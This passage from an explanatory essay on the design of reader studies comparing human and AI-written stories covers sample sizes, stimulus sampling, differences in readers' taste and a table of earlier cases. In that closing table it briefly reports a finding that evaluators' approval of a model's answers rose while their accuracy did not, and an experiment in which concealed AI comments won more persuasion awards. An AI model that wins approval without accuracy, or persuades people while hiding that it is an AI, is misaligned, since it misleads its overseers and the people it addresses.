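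Agreement among experts shows that their ratings aren't random, but experts who learned to admire the same things can all be misled by the same cue. Agreement is also often modest. In one set of stories that Marco and colleagues used, two creative-writing students rated each story, and their agreement was 0.48 out of 1. Agreement would be more persuasive among experts with very different training, especially after they had defended their ratings with passages from the text.

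### How many readers

Small effects require many readers. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing two groups:

n = 16s² / d²

Here n is the number of readers in each group, s is the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings spread around their average), and d is the difference to detect. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of finding a real difference of d at the usual 5% significance level. For that chance, d must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(2s²/n). Solving for n gives the factor 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

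With a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of 0.3, as in the invented ratings, the rule gives 16 × 4 / 0.09, or about 711 readers per group. A standard deviation of 2 is realistic. In Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), volunteers at a public library scored three stories from 0 to 10, with standard deviations from 1.7 to 2.3.

Every reader in the eight-cell design contributes to the estimates of all three main effects, so about 1,422 readers, or 178 per cell, would be enough to test the label and the cue together. Detecting interactions takes many more readers. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 4², or 16, times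 as many people. The invented interactions are 0.2, two-thirds the size of the main effects, so detecting them takes nine times as many readers, or about 12,800.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A researcher who finds no overall effect of compliments, but a striking one among women reading science fiction, should be very cautious about the subgroup result.

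The number of readers needed to detect an interaction depends on its form, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives recommendations for twelve types. If a cue worked when readers believed that a person had written the story but not when it carried an AI label, the interaction would be twice the cue's average effect, and detecting it would take no more readers than detecting the average effect.

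### How many stories

Adding readers to a study can't make up for using too few stories. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments with words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment, in which two researchers test people on different sets of nouns and verbs. Both find a significant difference between nouns and verbs, but in opposite directions. Each result may hold for new participants, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. On his Stanford page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark writes that ignoring the choice of items leads to claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

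The same applies to comparing human and model-written stories. Suppose that the stories on each side differ in how much readers like them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If there are k stories and n readers per side, and each reader rates one story, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (2²/n + 0.5²/k)).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, researchers need to get this below about 0.11.

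| Stories per side | Standard error with 711 readers per side | Standard error with unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A comparison with only three stories per side can't give a reliable answer, however many readers take part. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that the same limit applies to psychology experiments in general. They cite one field where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli, the people or things that participants responded to. Their solution, set out in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), is to use mixed models, statistical analyses that treat both the participants and the stimuli as samples.

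Estimates of the label's and the cue's effects are less vulnerable to this problem. Every story appears under both labels and in both versions, so a story that everyone loves raises both averages equally. The remaining risk depends on how much the label's or cue's effect varies from story to story. Sears and Weisberg's six stories are therefore better evidence about the effect of labels than about whether ChatGPT writes better than people.

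Farrell's library readers gave ChatGPT's two stories average ratings of 7.3 and 7.4, and one by Alberto Moravia 6.8, but a single story can't represent Moravia's work, let alone that of human writers in general. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of stories. A hundred students wrote 100 stories, ChatGPT wrote another 100 on the same topics, and 380 people read one story each. Readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories but found them no less novel or entertaining. By Lehr's rule, though, a study with 190 readers per group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.29 standard deviations, or nearly 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 2, so this one could easily have missed a smaller difference in entertainment.

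A model's output also varies when the prompt stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that treating one response as typical of its prompt repeats Clark's fallacy. Researchers should therefore use many prompts, generate several stories from each, and avoid keeping only the best.

### Whose standard of quality?

Marco and colleagues question whether every story has one correct rating, as we have assumed so far by treating W as a single number. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, then checked which features the predictions relied on.

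The program sorted the readers into two groups without any information about their expertise. Most of the general readers were in one group, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most of the critics and professional writers were in the other, for whom range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more. Marco and colleagues conclude that readers prefer AI's stories when the stories' features match their tastes, and that this helps to explain why studies disagree.

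| Readers | Human competition | How often readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Ordinary film synopses | 57.6% |
| Creative-writing students | Five stories in the style of John Kennedy Toole | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

These results involve older models, which faced stronger competition when the readers were more expert. Each reader also rated stories from only one collection, so the two groups may differ partly because they read different texts and filled in different forms. Researchers would need students and critics to rate the same stories to distinguish differences in taste from differences in material. Marco and colleagues also note that their data are observational, so only an experiment that changes one feature at a time could show what causes a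 preference.

Even so, readers differ in taste, and W may differ between them. A compliment therefore sways a reader if it moves her rating away from what her own standards would support, whatever a critic might think. Researchers could estimate those standards from her ratings of stories without compliments, predict her rating of a story that has one, and check whether her actual rating is higher.

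The weakness of this method is that it learns a reader's standards from her past ratings, which may already reflect other cues. If she has always given high marks to stories that state their themes, the program will treat this as her taste. That may well be correct, but only she can say whether she stands by this preference, and she would first need to know she has it.

Some judgements are sounder than others, even though readers have their own standards. A reader who praises the consistency of "Fifty Minutes" is wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, whatever her taste in fiction. But a prize or a reward model has to combine many people's standards into one verdict, and a story can win or lose depending on which group's standards are used, even if it deceives no one.

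### What the earlier cases controlled

| Case and finding | Independent check on merit | Authorship label | Version without the cue | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: approval rose without accuracy | Answer key or program tests | Evaluators didn't know which version of the model wrote each answer | No | 250 questions per task |
| Heilig: GPT models preferred nonsense | Partial, since the text made no sense | None | Yes, a plain version | Variations on one scene |
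| Sears and Weisberg: ChatGPT's text and the human label both helped | None | Random, half of them false | No | 6 stories |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: experts preferred a fine-tuned model | Expert agreement only | Hidden | No | Excerpts in the styles of up to 50 authors |
| Unslop contest: Gwern found allegories that judges had missed | None | Everyone knew that AI wrote the stories | No | 18 files of finalist and semifinalist stories |
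| Forum stories: some readers felt betrayed after disclosure | None | Known for Bjartur's stories, revealed late for Stwerner's | No | 3 stories |
| Zurich experiment: AI comments won more deltas | None | Concealed | No | 478 posts analysed |
| Commonwealth prize: suspicion of AI overshadowed the winner | None | Judges assumed a person, later readers had heard the accusations | No | 5 winners |

Heilig's plain version comes closest to a cue-removal test, but his evaluators were models and he changed nearly everything about the scene at once. None of the studies of human readers combined random labels with versions that lacked a suspected cue. Sears and Weisberg could have done so without recruiting more readers. If half of their 1,682 readers had read the stories without the sentences that state the theme, the sample would have been large enough, by Lehr's rule, to detect an average cue effect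 of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.
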